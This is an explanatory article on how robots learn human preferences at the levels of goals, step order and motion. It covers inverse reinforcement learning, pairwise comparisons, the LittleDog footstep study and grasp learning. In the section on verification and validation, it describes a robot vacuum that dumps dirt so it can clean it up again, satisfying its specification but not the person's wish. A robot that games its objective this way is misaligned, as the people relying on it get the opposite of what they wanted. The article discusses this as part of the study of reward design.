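# Learning Human Preferences at Several Levels, from Goals to Motion, from Demonstrations and Feedback

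## What it means for a preference to have levels, and how machines learn one

Preference learning in robotics covers the methods by which a machine works out what a person wants from examples or feedback, without a written formula for it. These preferences come at several levels of abstraction. For a robot that carries a cup of coffee to a table, the goal is that the coffee ends up on the table, and at the end of the run the robot has either met that goal or failed. The person may also care about the order of the steps, for instance that the robot clears a space on the table before it picks up the cup. Nearly everyone will also care how the robot moves, including how far it tilts the cup, how fast it swings its arm and how close it comes to people in the room. Tilt, speed and distance to a person are features, meaning measurable properties of a state or a movement. More specifically, they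 are motion features, because they describe how the robot moves rather than what it achieves.

A robot can do well at one level and badly at another. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated household tasks in which a preference leaves the goal unchanged and restricts only how the robot reaches it. A motion preference might be to keep a mug away from one part of the table, and a skill preference might be to set it down with the handle facing outward. A user profile ("prefers to protect table surfaces") should lead the robot to choose a coaster. They tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, without first training it on preferences. The model completed 97.5% of the tasks with a motion preference but scored only 24.4% for satisfying the preference. With user profiles, both figures were 19.1%, because the preference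 determines which object to handle and a robot that overlooks it usually fails the task as well. Training on demonstrations raised the motion score to 85.4%, but the score was only 43.4% in room layouts new to the model.

The middle level is easiest to see when people do the work themselves. Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, watched 18 people assemble an IKEA bookcase, which takes 32 connections, with no instructions about the order. Some attached all the shelves in a row, while others alternated between shelves and boards. Among those who attached the shelves in a row, some fixed every shelf to the boards on one side first, and others finished each shelf on both sides before starting the next. Two people can therefore do the sub-tasks in the same order but the individual actions in different orders.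 A method that compares only complete action sequences will put these two people in different groups and lose what they share, which could help a robot hand them the right part next.

### Putting a wish into numbers

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. A reward function gives states or trajectories a number, which is higher for those the person prefers. The simplest reward function, still in use, is linear, R = w·φ, where φ is a list of feature values and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The reward is the sum of each feature value multiplied by its weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this form in *Asking Smarter Questions* for a simulated arm that carries a cup of coffee, with features for the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup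 stays. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its states.

For the coffee robot, suppose that delivery is worth 10, each second costs 0.1 and each unit of tilt costs 3, with tilt as one score for the whole run. Three runs then come out like this:

| Run | Delivers? | Seconds | Tilt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 10 | 0.3 | 10 − 1.0 − 0.9 = 8.1 |
| B | yes | 14 | 0.1 | 10 − 1.4 − 0.3 = 8.3 |
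| C | no | 8 | 0 | 0 − 0.8 − 0 = −0.8 |

Researchers don't just ask people for the weights, mostly because people don't know them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, the curb, pedestrians and the number of lane changes. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive, but did not believe that they could write down the weights for driving well. Engineers in that position adjust the weights by hand until the behavior looks right.

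The list of features should be checked as carefully as the weights. If φ has no entry for the distance to the laptop, no choice of w will keep the cup away from it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out that replacing the weighted sum with a more powerful function, such as a neural network, doesn't remove this limit, because the network still gets no information about the distance to the laptop.

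### Learning from demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized in 2000, starts from demonstrated behavior and searches for a reward function under which that behavior would be a good choice.

Abbeel and Ng's version uses feature expectations, the average feature totals that a policy accumulates, μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)], where t is the time step and γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected reward is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Averaging the feature totals over the demonstrations gives an estimate of the expert's feature expectations.

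A demonstration constrains w through the alternatives the person didn't choose. Suppose someone demonstrates run B, the only alternatives were A and C, and we ignore the discount γ. If B was the best choice, its reward is at least that of A. The delivery term is the same for both runs and cancels, so the penalty for four extra seconds is at most the penalty for 0.2 units of tilt. Equivalently, the penalty for a full unit of tilt is at least that for 20 seconds. B's reward is also at least that of C, so the reward for delivery is at least the combined penalty for 6 seconds and 0.1 units of tilt. Each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one part.

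In a real problem nobody can list all the alternatives, so Abbeel and Ng let the algorithm find them:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

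At the end, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The gap in reward, |w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)|, cannot exceed the length of w times the distance between the two lists of feature expectations, so it is at most ε. The learner therefore does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, without knowing that function. The number of demonstrations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

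This guarantee is narrower than it sounds, because a mixture of policies may match the person's behavior only on average. At the start of each run, the robot picks one policy at random, according to the mixture's weights, and follows it throughout. If a person always carries a cup at a tilt of 0.2, a robot that uses 0.1 in half its runs and 0.3 in the other half matches that average exactly. Under a linear reward, the two are equally good. But if the coffee spills at 0.25, the person would not consider them equally good, because the robot spills it whenever it uses 0.3.

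As Abbeel and Ng note, the guarantee also does not determine the reward function. The weights from the table (10 for delivery, 0.1 per second, 3 per unit of tilt) satisfy both inequalities from run B, but so do 20, 0.2 and 6, and so do 1, 0 and 1, which describe a person who is in no hurry. Even 0, 0 and 0 satisfy them, because every run then earns zero and B is as good as any other. A robot that optimized this all-zero reward would have no reason to deliver the coffee. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) restates Ng and Russell's general result that the reward functions consistent with a policy fill a region bounded by such inequalities, which has infinitely many members and always includes the all-zero reward. More data of the same kind may not help, because even perfect knowledge of the optimal behavior leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and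 Szpruch note.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced the assumption that a person chooses the best trajectory with the assumption that they are more likely to choose better ones. In its model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to its reward, so trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and a better trajectory is exponentially more likely than a worse one. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrated feature totals, this one has the greatest entropy, which means it favors no trajectory more than the matching requires.

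Fitting the weights then takes repeated small corrections. Each correction subtracts the model's expected total for a feature from the demonstrated total and moves that feature's weight in the direction of the difference. With the weights in the table and only the three runs to choose from, the model gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.55 and C almost nothing, for an expected tilt of 0.19 and an expected time of 12.2 seconds. If the person demonstrates B every time, the demonstrated totals are 0.1 and 14 seconds, so the corrected reward penalizes tilt more and time less. The corrections stop when the totals match. The all-zero reward no longer fits the demonstrations well, because it would make all three runs equally likely and the person's consistent choice of B an unlikely coincidence. The fitted weights are only as good as the method's assumption about how people err.

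Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They separated two levels, treating each trip's destination as a known goal and learning weights only for features of the route: types of road, speeds, numbers of lanes and kinds of turn. They assumed that these weights stay the same wherever the driver is going, which let them pool thousands of trips with different goals into one estimate. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' real routes, against 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. So the drivers cared about more than time, although the margin is not large. The assumption of constant weights fails for a driver who takes the highway to the airport and quiet streets home.

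One ambiguity remains, mainly for motion features. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright in every demonstration but pass the laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too occupied with the cup to keep a consistent distance. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds this to the maximum-entropy model by multiplying each feature's weight by a second number, for how much attention the demonstrator gave that feature. Only the product affects behavior, so if the attention was zero, every weight fits the demonstrations equally well, and standard methods will treat the variation as indifference. To resolve this, the robot names the features that vary suspiciously and asks for new demonstrations with those in mind.

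### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations also assume that a person can perform the task, and it is hard to demonstrate good movement for a machine with many joints and a nonhuman shape. Judging movement is easier than demonstrating it. In preference-based learning, a person says which of two trajectories is better, and the algorithm infers the reward function from many such answers.

The usual link between answers and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model: P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a large difference gives a probability close to 0 or 1. The maximum-entropy model gives the same formula when there are only two trajectories to choose from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the model to the Elo ratings of chess players,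 where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the reward, an algorithm starts from a guess at the weights, computes the probability of each answer the person gave, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores highly on the fitted reward. Christiano and colleagues ran both steps at the same time, using a deep neural network instead of the weighted sum in the coffee example. The policy produced clips of one or two seconds, contractors took three to five seconds to answer each comparison, and the reward function kept changing as the policy trained. This worked for simulated robots and Atari games with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The optimization step is harder on real robots. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes PPO,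 a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as needing too many trial runs to be practical on hardware.

Comparisons narrow down the reward more than demonstrations by a perfect expert do, but they don't determine it completely. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 100 to every trajectory's reward changes nothing. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that the scores are fixed only up to such a constant. Doubling every weight leaves the best trajectory the same, but it makes the model predict that the person will answer more consistently.

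Now put the three coffee runs through the formula. The difference between B and A is

R(B) − R(A) = (10 − 10) − 0.1 × (14 − 10) − 3 × (0.1 − 0.3) = 0 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2,

and σ(0.2) is 0.55. Between B and C it is

R(B) − R(C) = (10 − 0) − 0.1 × (14 − 8) − 3 × (0.1 − 0) = 10 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 9.1,

and σ(9.1) is about 0.9999.

When a person compares two successful runs, the goal term cancels. The model predicts the same 0.55 whether delivery is worth 5, 10 or 5,000, so the robot cannot learn from these comparisons how much delivery matters. When one run succeeds and the other fails, the goal term far outweighs everything else. Suppose the person does not mind tilt at all. The chance that they prefer B to A drops from 0.55 to 0.40, a difference that a few hundred answers will reveal. The chance that they prefer B to C is still 0.9999, so comparing a success with a failure reveals almost nothing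 about preferences below the goal level, such as tilt.

During fitting, each answer moves each weight in proportion to how surprising the answer was (one minus its predicted probability) times the difference between the two runs in that feature. When the person picks B over A, the push on the tilt weight is 0.45 × 0.2, or 0.09, toward a larger penalty for tilt. When they pick B over C, the push is 0.0001 × 0.1, thousands of times weaker, and it is in the wrong direction because B tilted the cup more than C did. This wrong push is much stronger early in training, before the algorithm has learned that delivery matters. With all weights at zero, both answers are equally surprising, and the algorithm treats the choice of B over C as fair evidence that the person likes a tilted cup. A robot that fails by barely moving also keeps the cup steady, so comparisons between successful runs have to correct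 this error later.

If people always prefer success to failure, no finite delivery weight fits their answers best. A weight of 20 fits slightly better than 10, and 40 fits better still. In practice, a penalty on large weights, chosen by the programmer, keeps the weight from growing indefinitely. The comparisons show that delivery matters more than a bit of tilt, but they provide little information about how much more.

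People also make mistakes. When the predicted probability is 0.9999, one absent-minded click on C would have a large effect on the fit, because the model predicts such a click only about once in nine thousand answers. Christiano and colleagues reduce this effect by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This lowers the 0.9999 to 0.95 and barely changes the 0.55. The assumption is sensible, but it doesn't solve the main difficulty, because an answer that everyone would give still reveals almost nothing about tilt.

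What a learned reward captures thus depends heavily on which pairs people are asked to compare. Pukdee and colleagues prove a version of this for people whose choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted model then comes as close as it can to the real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. A dataset full of successes compared with failures will produce a reward function that is excellent at telling them apart but may be very unreliable at judging tilt. They also find that learning is more efficient when the comparisons connect the options well. In the coffee case, if people only compare successes with successes and failures with failures, no comparison links the two groups, so the value of delivery stays undetermined.

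One way around this is to change what the person attends to. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot say which features it is uncertain about and ask the person to compare two trajectories on those features alone. The model then drops every other feature from the Bradley-Terry formula. The robot has to pick trajectories that differ on the chosen features, because otherwise the answer carries no information. In a user study, both this explanation and a better choice of questions improved the recovered reward. Telling people to judge the coffee robot only on tilt would remove the delivery term even between B and C, but this works only if they can ignore that one of the runs never brought the coffee.

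### Checking the preference and checking the robot

A robot that perfectly maximizes its learned reward may still do the wrong thing. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) distinguish verification from validation. Verification ("Did I build the system right?") checks the machine against a specification, which is any explicit statement of what it should do, such as a reward function, a formula or a list of goals. Validation ("Did I build the right system?") checks whether the specification matches what the person wants. Usage varies, and Brown and colleagues use the term "value alignment verification" for a test of whether a robot shares a person's values, which is validation in this sense.

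Russell and colleagues borrow a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It dumps the dirt on the floor, cleans it up and dumps it again. It meets its specification perfectly, but the specification should have been about how clean the floor is. Similarly, an engineer could prove that the coffee robot maximizes 10 for delivery minus 0.1 per second minus 3 per unit of tilt, and the robot could still carry the cup an inch from somebody's face, because no term in the sum depends on the cup's distance from faces. A further proof will not help, because nobody has a formal definition of "what the person wants" to prove things about.

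That leaves people as the judges, and they are not always reliable about their own wishes. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), a study of how objects should be arranged, participants tended to agree that the specification an algorithm had inferred from demonstrations captured what they had intended, but tended to disagree that the one they had provided themselves did.

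Reading a finished specification is no easier. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time such as "eventually reach the flag" or "never enter this area". For each set of rules, participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed it would win a simple game of capture the flag. They chose the right one of three answers 45% of the time. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. The rules were about goals, and every case had a clear right answer. Participants leaned toward approving the rules, and when the rules allowed their own team to lose, they missed it more than half the time.

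## A four-legged robot taught its route and its footsteps separately

A person who struggles to judge a whole specification may still be able to judge one piece of behavior. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2007) taught a four-legged robot to cross rough terrain. The goal was always to reach the far side. Below that goal, an expert gave advice separately on the route the body should take and on where the feet should land.

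Boston Dynamics made the robot, LittleDog. Kolter and Ng (2010) report in *The Stanford LittleDog* that it weighs about 3 kg and has legs 15 cm long. The harder of their two terrains rose to 11.7 cm, more than three-quarters of the length of the robot's legs, so a careless step could easily tip it over.

### Why nobody could demonstrate the crossing

Earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods needed complete demonstrations. For LittleDog, that would mean specifying every foot position from one side of the terrain to the other. Each position involves a trade-off among the slope and roughness of the ground, the difference in height between the feet, the stability of the triangle formed by the three feet that stay on the ground, and progress toward the goal. Even an expert finds it very hard to make these trade-offs well for a whole crossing.

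Abbeel and Ng's method also posed a computational problem, because it repeatedly computes the best policy for a candidate reward function. Describing the positions of LittleDog's 12 motorized joints and the position and orientation of its body takes 18 numbers, even without its speeds. Standard reinforcement learning could not search a space of that size.

The robot's control system already split the problem among three planners. One chose a path for the center of the body, the second chose footsteps along that path, and the third worked out the joint movements. Kolter and colleagues let the expert teach the first two separately. For the route, the expert drew a complete body path across the terrain, which is easy because the expert can ignore the feet. For the footsteps, the expert watched the robot walk and, when it stepped somewhere bad, clicked on a better spot on a computer screen, so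 the expert never had to plan a whole sequence of steps.

### One set of weights for both levels

The footstep planner scores a foothold with the linear reward R = w·φ, for which Kolter and Ng list 25 features. Twenty of them describe the ground in squares of four sizes around the foothold, from 2.5 to 10.5 cm across. For each size, they measure how much the height varies, how steep the slope is in each of two directions, and how far the highest and lowest points are from the foothold's height. The rest include whether a leg would hit something, how far the foothold is from where the foot would ideally land, and the size of the support triangle.

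The route planner knows only where the center of the body is, and many combinations of foot positions are possible for each such location. Kolter and colleagues set the reward of a high-level state (a body position) to the average reward of the low-level states (foot positions) that belong to it:

R(high) = average of w·φ(low) = w · (average of φ(low)).

The weights w can be factored out of the average, so the same weights apply at both levels. A click on a foothold can therefore change how the robot ranks routes, and a drawn route can change how it ranks footholds.

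Both kinds of advice become inequalities in w. When the expert clicks on a foothold, the inequalities constrain the rewards of single states, requiring that foothold's reward to be at least as high as that of every other foothold within reach. When the expert draws a path, the inequalities constrain the values of whole policies, requiring the path's total reward to be at least as high as that of every other path across the same terrain.

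A made-up example shows how the two kinds of advice work together. Suppose that only roughness and slope matter, with penalties r and s per unit. The expert picks a foothold with roughness 1 and slope 3 over one with roughness 2 and slope 1. Then r + 3s ≤ 2r + s, so r is at least 2s. The expert also draws a path with a total roughness of 10 and a total slope of 4, when the alternative had 7 and 12. Then 10r + 4s ≤ 7r + 12s, so r is at most about 2.67s. Together, the two pieces of advice put r between 2s and about 2.67s, a much narrower range than either allows alone.

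The all-zero reward still satisfies both inequalities. To make it unattractive, the method asks the expert's choice to win by a margin of 1 and looks for the smallest weights that achieve this, which in the example are r = 5 and s = 2. Experts also make mistakes, and their advice may conflict, so each piece of advice gets a slack variable: an amount by which it may miss the margin, at a price. The full problem is to minimize

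½‖w‖² + C_low·Σξ + C_high·Ση

subject to

- w·φ(clicked foothold) ≥ w·φ(other foothold) + 1 − ξ, for every correction and every other foothold within reach;
- w·μ(drawn path) ≥ w·μ(other path) + 1 − η, for every drawn path and every alternative.

Here μ is the feature totals along a path, ξ and η are the slack variables, and the designer sets C_low and C_high to weight each kind of advice. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

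It does have an enormous number of constraints, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Kolter and colleagues add only the ones that matter:

1. Start with the footstep constraints and no path constraints.
2. Solve the problem to get the current weights.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best body path under those weights. If this path breaks the rule that the drawn path should win, add that constraint and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

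As in Abbeel and Ng's loop, reinforcement learning supplies the alternatives that the expert rejected, but here it only has to plan a path for the body, which is a much smaller problem. The footstep corrections constrain the reward directly, so learning from them requires no planning for the feet.

This shortcut assumes that with each click the expert judges that foothold alone. If the expert accepts slightly worse ground because it makes the next step easier, the method will learn a preference for that kind of ground.

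### Whether the average is the right link

The averaging rule decides how a preference about feet becomes a preference about routes, and other rules are possible. Kolter and colleagues mention two: the maximum, for a robot that always finds the best foothold available, and the minimum, for a robot that should be safe in the worst case. Consider three patches of ground with four footholds each:

| Patch | Foothold rewards | Average | Worst | Best |
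|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat with one hole | 0, 0, 0, −8 | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| Evenly rough | −3, −3, −3, −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Mostly holes | 0, −8, −8, −8 | −6 | −8 | 0 |

The average ranks the flat patch with one hole above the evenly rough one, but an expert who worries about falls might well prefer the rough patch because its worst spot is better. The average can also be too cautious. It ranks the patch that is mostly holes far below the evenly rough one, although a robot that places its feet accurately could use the single good foothold and be unaffected by the holes.

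Which rule is best depends partly on how precisely the robot steps. If it aims for the good foothold among the holes but, with probability p, lands on one of the four footholds at random, the patch is worth −6p, which is better than −3 when p is below one half. Kolter and colleagues suggest that averaging may have worked well in practice because it allows for this kind of randomness. They averaged only the footholds within 3 cm of each foot's "home" position, where the foot would stand if the ground made no difference.

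Averaging has a mathematical advantage too, because it keeps the high-level reward linear in w. With a maximum or a minimum, the foothold that counts would depend on w, and learning w would no longer be a single convex problem. This is a good practical reason to use the average, but it isn't evidence of how people weigh routes against footsteps.

The shared weights are also an assumption, and they can't represent someone who accepts steep ground on a route but insists on flat ground under each foot. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) instead uses a separate reward function for each level. Its low-level reward also depends on the current subtask, so the same movement can be good during one subtask and bad during another. This allows more kinds of preference, but advice about one level no longer automatically applies to the other.

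### Ten minutes of teaching

The robot's entire training data consisted of one drawn path and 20 footstep corrections, all on an easier terrain that rose to 8.0 cm. Collecting them took about 10 minutes. Kolter and colleagues then timed the robot on this terrain and on the harder one, which it had not trained on:

| Advice used | Training terrain | Test terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.03 s | 35.25 s |
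| Footsteps only | 33.46 s | 45.70 s |
| Path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.25 s | fell |

When the robot already had the footstep corrections, adding the drawn path saved only about two seconds on the training terrain. It saved more than ten on the test terrain, because without it the robot took a very roundabout route. With the path alone, the robot fell even on the training terrain, which it could cross without any learning. A drawn path probably gives too little information about individual footholds. It constrains only averages over patches of ground, and Kolter and Ng leave some features, such as the size of the support triangle, out of route planning, so the path provides no evidence about those features' weights.

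These are single times without any measure of spread, so the two-second difference may mean little. The falls and the ten-second difference are more convincing. Before this project, the researchers had spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, and none of their attempts did significantly better than the one learned from 10 minutes of advice. Kolter and Ng's later system, which also learned its costs this way, averaged 6.3 cm per second in one round of official tests, where the requirement was 4.2, on terrain the team had hardly been able to practice on. But many other parts of that system affected its speed.

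Ordinary, "flat" apprenticeship learning would have been infeasible on the robot, so Kolter and colleagues compared it with their hierarchical method in a simulated grid of 100 rooms. The high-level planner chose a sequence of rooms, and the low-level planner found a way through each. The hierarchical method produced better policies when there were few demonstrated actions. With many, the flat method did better because it planned over the whole grid at once, while the hierarchical planner fixed its sequence of rooms based on averages. More advice cannot remove this disadvantage, which comes from how the planner divides the problem. Using advice at both levels also worked better than using advice at either level alone, although Kolter and colleagues point out that their method had more data in this comparison.

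In the grid, the researchers had chosen the true reward themselves, so they could measure how far each policy fell short of the best possible one. They had no such standard for LittleDog. Kolter and Ng report that the learned costs generally favored flat ground over ground near a cliff, as expected, but that the precise trade-offs were "difficult to evaluate" except through the robot's performance. Crossing times and falls show whether the robot reached its goal and how quickly, but not whether w matches what the expert prefers. An expert might take three more seconds to stay farther from an edge, and a robot that ignored this preference would get a better time.

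A more direct check would hold out some of the footstep corrections and test whether the learned weights predict them. This test would still treat the expert's clicks as correct, including any that were really about the next step. The gap may not have mattered much for LittleDog, since the researchers mainly wanted a robot that was fast and stayed upright, and used the footstep advice to get there. The gap matters more when people care about the movement itself.

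### Finding subgoals in the demonstrations

Kolter and colleagues also chose the levels of LittleDog's controller themselves. Their method takes the division into route and footsteps as given, and they remarked that control tasks often have a natural division. Many newer methods still depend on people to define the levels. *SPLASH!* (2025) learns from demonstrations given as sequences of subtasks, and the designer defines the low-level behaviors in advance. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) starts from expert demonstrations that are already divided into subtasks. It uses the reward model trained so far to label the subtasks in less successful attempts, because dividing those by hand would be laborious and prone to error.

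Other researchers try to find the divisions in the demonstrations themselves. The simplest way to start is to cut every demonstration into the same number of equal parts. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a 2019 method by Paul and colleagues that does this and then trains a classifier to improve the boundaries. Someone still has to choose the number of parts, and the parts have to come in the same order in every demonstration.

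In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) find subgoals by looking for places where the motion changes. Their algorithm slides a short window along each demonstration and groups the windows by the kind of movement they contain. It marks each switch from one group to another, then groups these marks across demonstrations. Places where the marks collect become subgoals. The robot also gets a memory with one yes-or-no entry for each subgoal, recording whether it has been reached. Ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then fits weights to the features and the memory together.

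From five demonstrations of parallel parking in simulation, this method found two subgoals: getting the car into position and turning it to the right angle before reversing. The memory helped most when the car could not sense its own speed, because the correct action at a given spot then depended on which stage the car had reached. After 2,000 practice runs it parked correctly 86% of the time, compared with less than 10% for inverse reinforcement learning without subgoals. Krishnan and colleagues also built a maze with only one route, where the extra subgoals made learning 60% slower.

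The same group's *SWIRL* (2016) develops this approach. In the group's experiments, SWIRL reached a 60% success rate in a third of the time steps that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning needed, and a surgical robot used it to generalize from demonstrations of straight cuts to sequences of curved ones. SWIRL assumes that every demonstration succeeds and passes through the subgoals in the same order. The people who assembled the IKEA bookcase all finished it, but in different orders, so their demonstrations would violate this assumption. Other methods learn the order of steps separately, as a formula in temporal logic.

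A change in motion is also only indirect evidence of a change in purpose. If every demonstrator swerves around the same obstacle, the swerve may look like a subgoal. Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Michini and How in 2012, tries instead to infer what each action was for. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) that the method assumes the person has one subgoal in mind at every step, usually a single state to reach, and sets no limit on the number of subgoals. Before taking into account where an action leads, the model gives a higher probability to subgoals that already have many actions. If six actions have been assigned to the cup and three to the shelf, and the designer gives new subgoals a weight of 1, the next action has a prior probability of 0.6 for the cup,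 0.3 for the shelf and 0.1 for a new subgoal. The model then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each subgoal explains the action.

This way, the number of subgoals comes from the data, but the prior doesn't consider when or where an action happened, so a brief wobble of the hand can look like a new subgoal. The model also can't apply the plan to new situations, because it uses the same 0.6 and 0.3 in any new state, even if the robot is already holding the cup. Šošić and colleagues found that the formula for how well a subgoal explains an action favors places that are easy to reach or stay in. For a simple upward path on a grid, it gave high probability to the upper corners, although nothing in the path pointed toward them. Their version accounts for how close actions are in space or time and compares actions by their relative advantage. It outperformed the original on all their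 tasks. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the original method also requires a lot of computation for long trajectories and large state spaces.

Some preferences about motion apply only during part of a task. For example, a person may want a cup kept upright only while it is full. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes Park and colleagues' (2020) extension of the Bayesian method, which also infers which parts of a demonstration a constraint on the features applies to.

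"Multi-intention" methods learn several reward functions from unlabeled demonstrations. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers the number of reward functions from the data but assumes that each trajectory follows only one. It can therefore separate people who do a task in different ways, but it can't find the steps within one person's run. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) allows the reward function to switch at any step. A small neural network with a memory of the run so far estimates which reward function is active. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each action to the reward functions, in proportion to the network's estimate and to how well each one explains the action, and then refits the network and the reward functions to those assignments. Because of the memory, a switch can depend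 on earlier events, as when an agent gives up after hitting the same barrier several times.

Sheng and colleagues applied this to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. With four reward functions and no labels, the method divided the recordings into phases the researchers could recognize as approaching or departing, grasping, carrying, and idling. These phases are plausible, although a person would hardly call approaching an object and moving away from it the same intention. To make the problem manageable, the researchers had reduced the camera images to 2,048 states and the arm's movements to 32 actions. They acknowledge that this loses the continuous detail that dexterous movement requires. Most preferences about motion would also show up in that detail.

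The number of steps is still hard to choose from the data alone. In *DDCO*, Krishnan, Fox and colleagues (2017) learned skills (policies for parts of a task) without inferring any rewards. They chose the number of skills that best predicted demonstrations held out of training, and that number also performed best in a simulated pushing task. Sheng and colleagues could not choose a number this way on the robot arm, because the fit to held-out demonstrations kept improving from two reward functions up to six, the most they tried. From five onward, the segments were too short to interpret, and some captured only small adjustments of the gripper, so Sheng and colleagues settled on four, where they could still name the segments.

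## Grasping and peeling: people judge results while robots choose motions

LittleDog's expert could draw a route and correct single footsteps, but few people could tell a five-fingered robot hand exactly where to stop in front of a bottle and at what angle to close on it. Nearly anyone, though, can see whether the hand lifted the bottle or knocked it over. In *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues (2018) therefore have people compare the results of two attempts, and the robot works out which motions produce the results they prefer.

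The robot chooses at two levels. For each object, an upper policy picks a type of grasp (a pinch, a power grasp or a medium wrap) and a place on the object. Each grasp type has its own lower policy, which picks ten motion parameters: three for the hand's position just before the grasp, three for its position during the grasp and four for its orientation. A hand-written function then reduces the whole attempt to an outcome, a short list of features that describe its effects. In the grasping experiment, these features are how far the object moved horizontally, how far it moved vertically and how much it turned. Pinsler and colleagues mention that people might also judge how natural a grasp looked, but their experiment didn't include this.

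### Two reward models

Before it moves, the robot has to predict how good a grasp will be from only the context (here 12 numbers describing the contact areas for the thumb and index finger) and the ten motion parameters it is considering. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) had learned a reward function directly from such inputs for a robot that hands objects to people. Pinsler and colleagues argue that this takes too many answers, because the answers have to cover all 22 dimensions instead of three.

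The number of dimensions matters because the reward model is a Gaussian process, which gives every possible input an estimated reward and an uncertainty, assuming that similar inputs have similar rewards. In the standard version, the correlation between the rewards of two inputs is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them in units that the algorithm fits to the data. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.01 at 3, so an answer about one input gives almost no information about a distant one. With 22 dimensions, a new grasp is likely to be far from all the earlier ones.

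Pinsler and colleagues therefore learn two reward models. The outcome model is a Gaussian process over the three outcome features, fitted to people's comparisons. It predicts the answers with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B)/s),

where m_A and m_B are the estimated rewards of the two outcomes, s combines the noise in people's answers with the model's own uncertainty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ has nearly the same S-shape as the function in the Bradley-Terry model.

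The motion model is a Gaussian process over the context and the motion parameters, with a separate one for each grasp type. It uses people's answers only through the outcome model, which estimates the reward of the result after every attempt. The motion model treats this estimate as a noisy measurement of how good the motion was in that context, so attempts that no person has judged still provide training data.

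The upper policy uses the motion model to score each combination of grasp type and place. The score is the average of m + √β·u over motions sampled from the lower policy, where m is the estimated reward and u is the uncertainty. *Data-Efficient Learning of Robotic Grasps From Human Preferences* (Pinsler, 2017), a thesis on the same system, sets β to 2·log(N)/N_k, where N is the total number of attempts and N_k is the number with that grasp type. Suppose the robot has tried 90 pinches, with an estimated reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and 10 power grasps, with an estimated reward of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.6. The pinch scores 1.0 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 1.06 and the power grasp scores 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 1.38, so the robot tries a power grasp.

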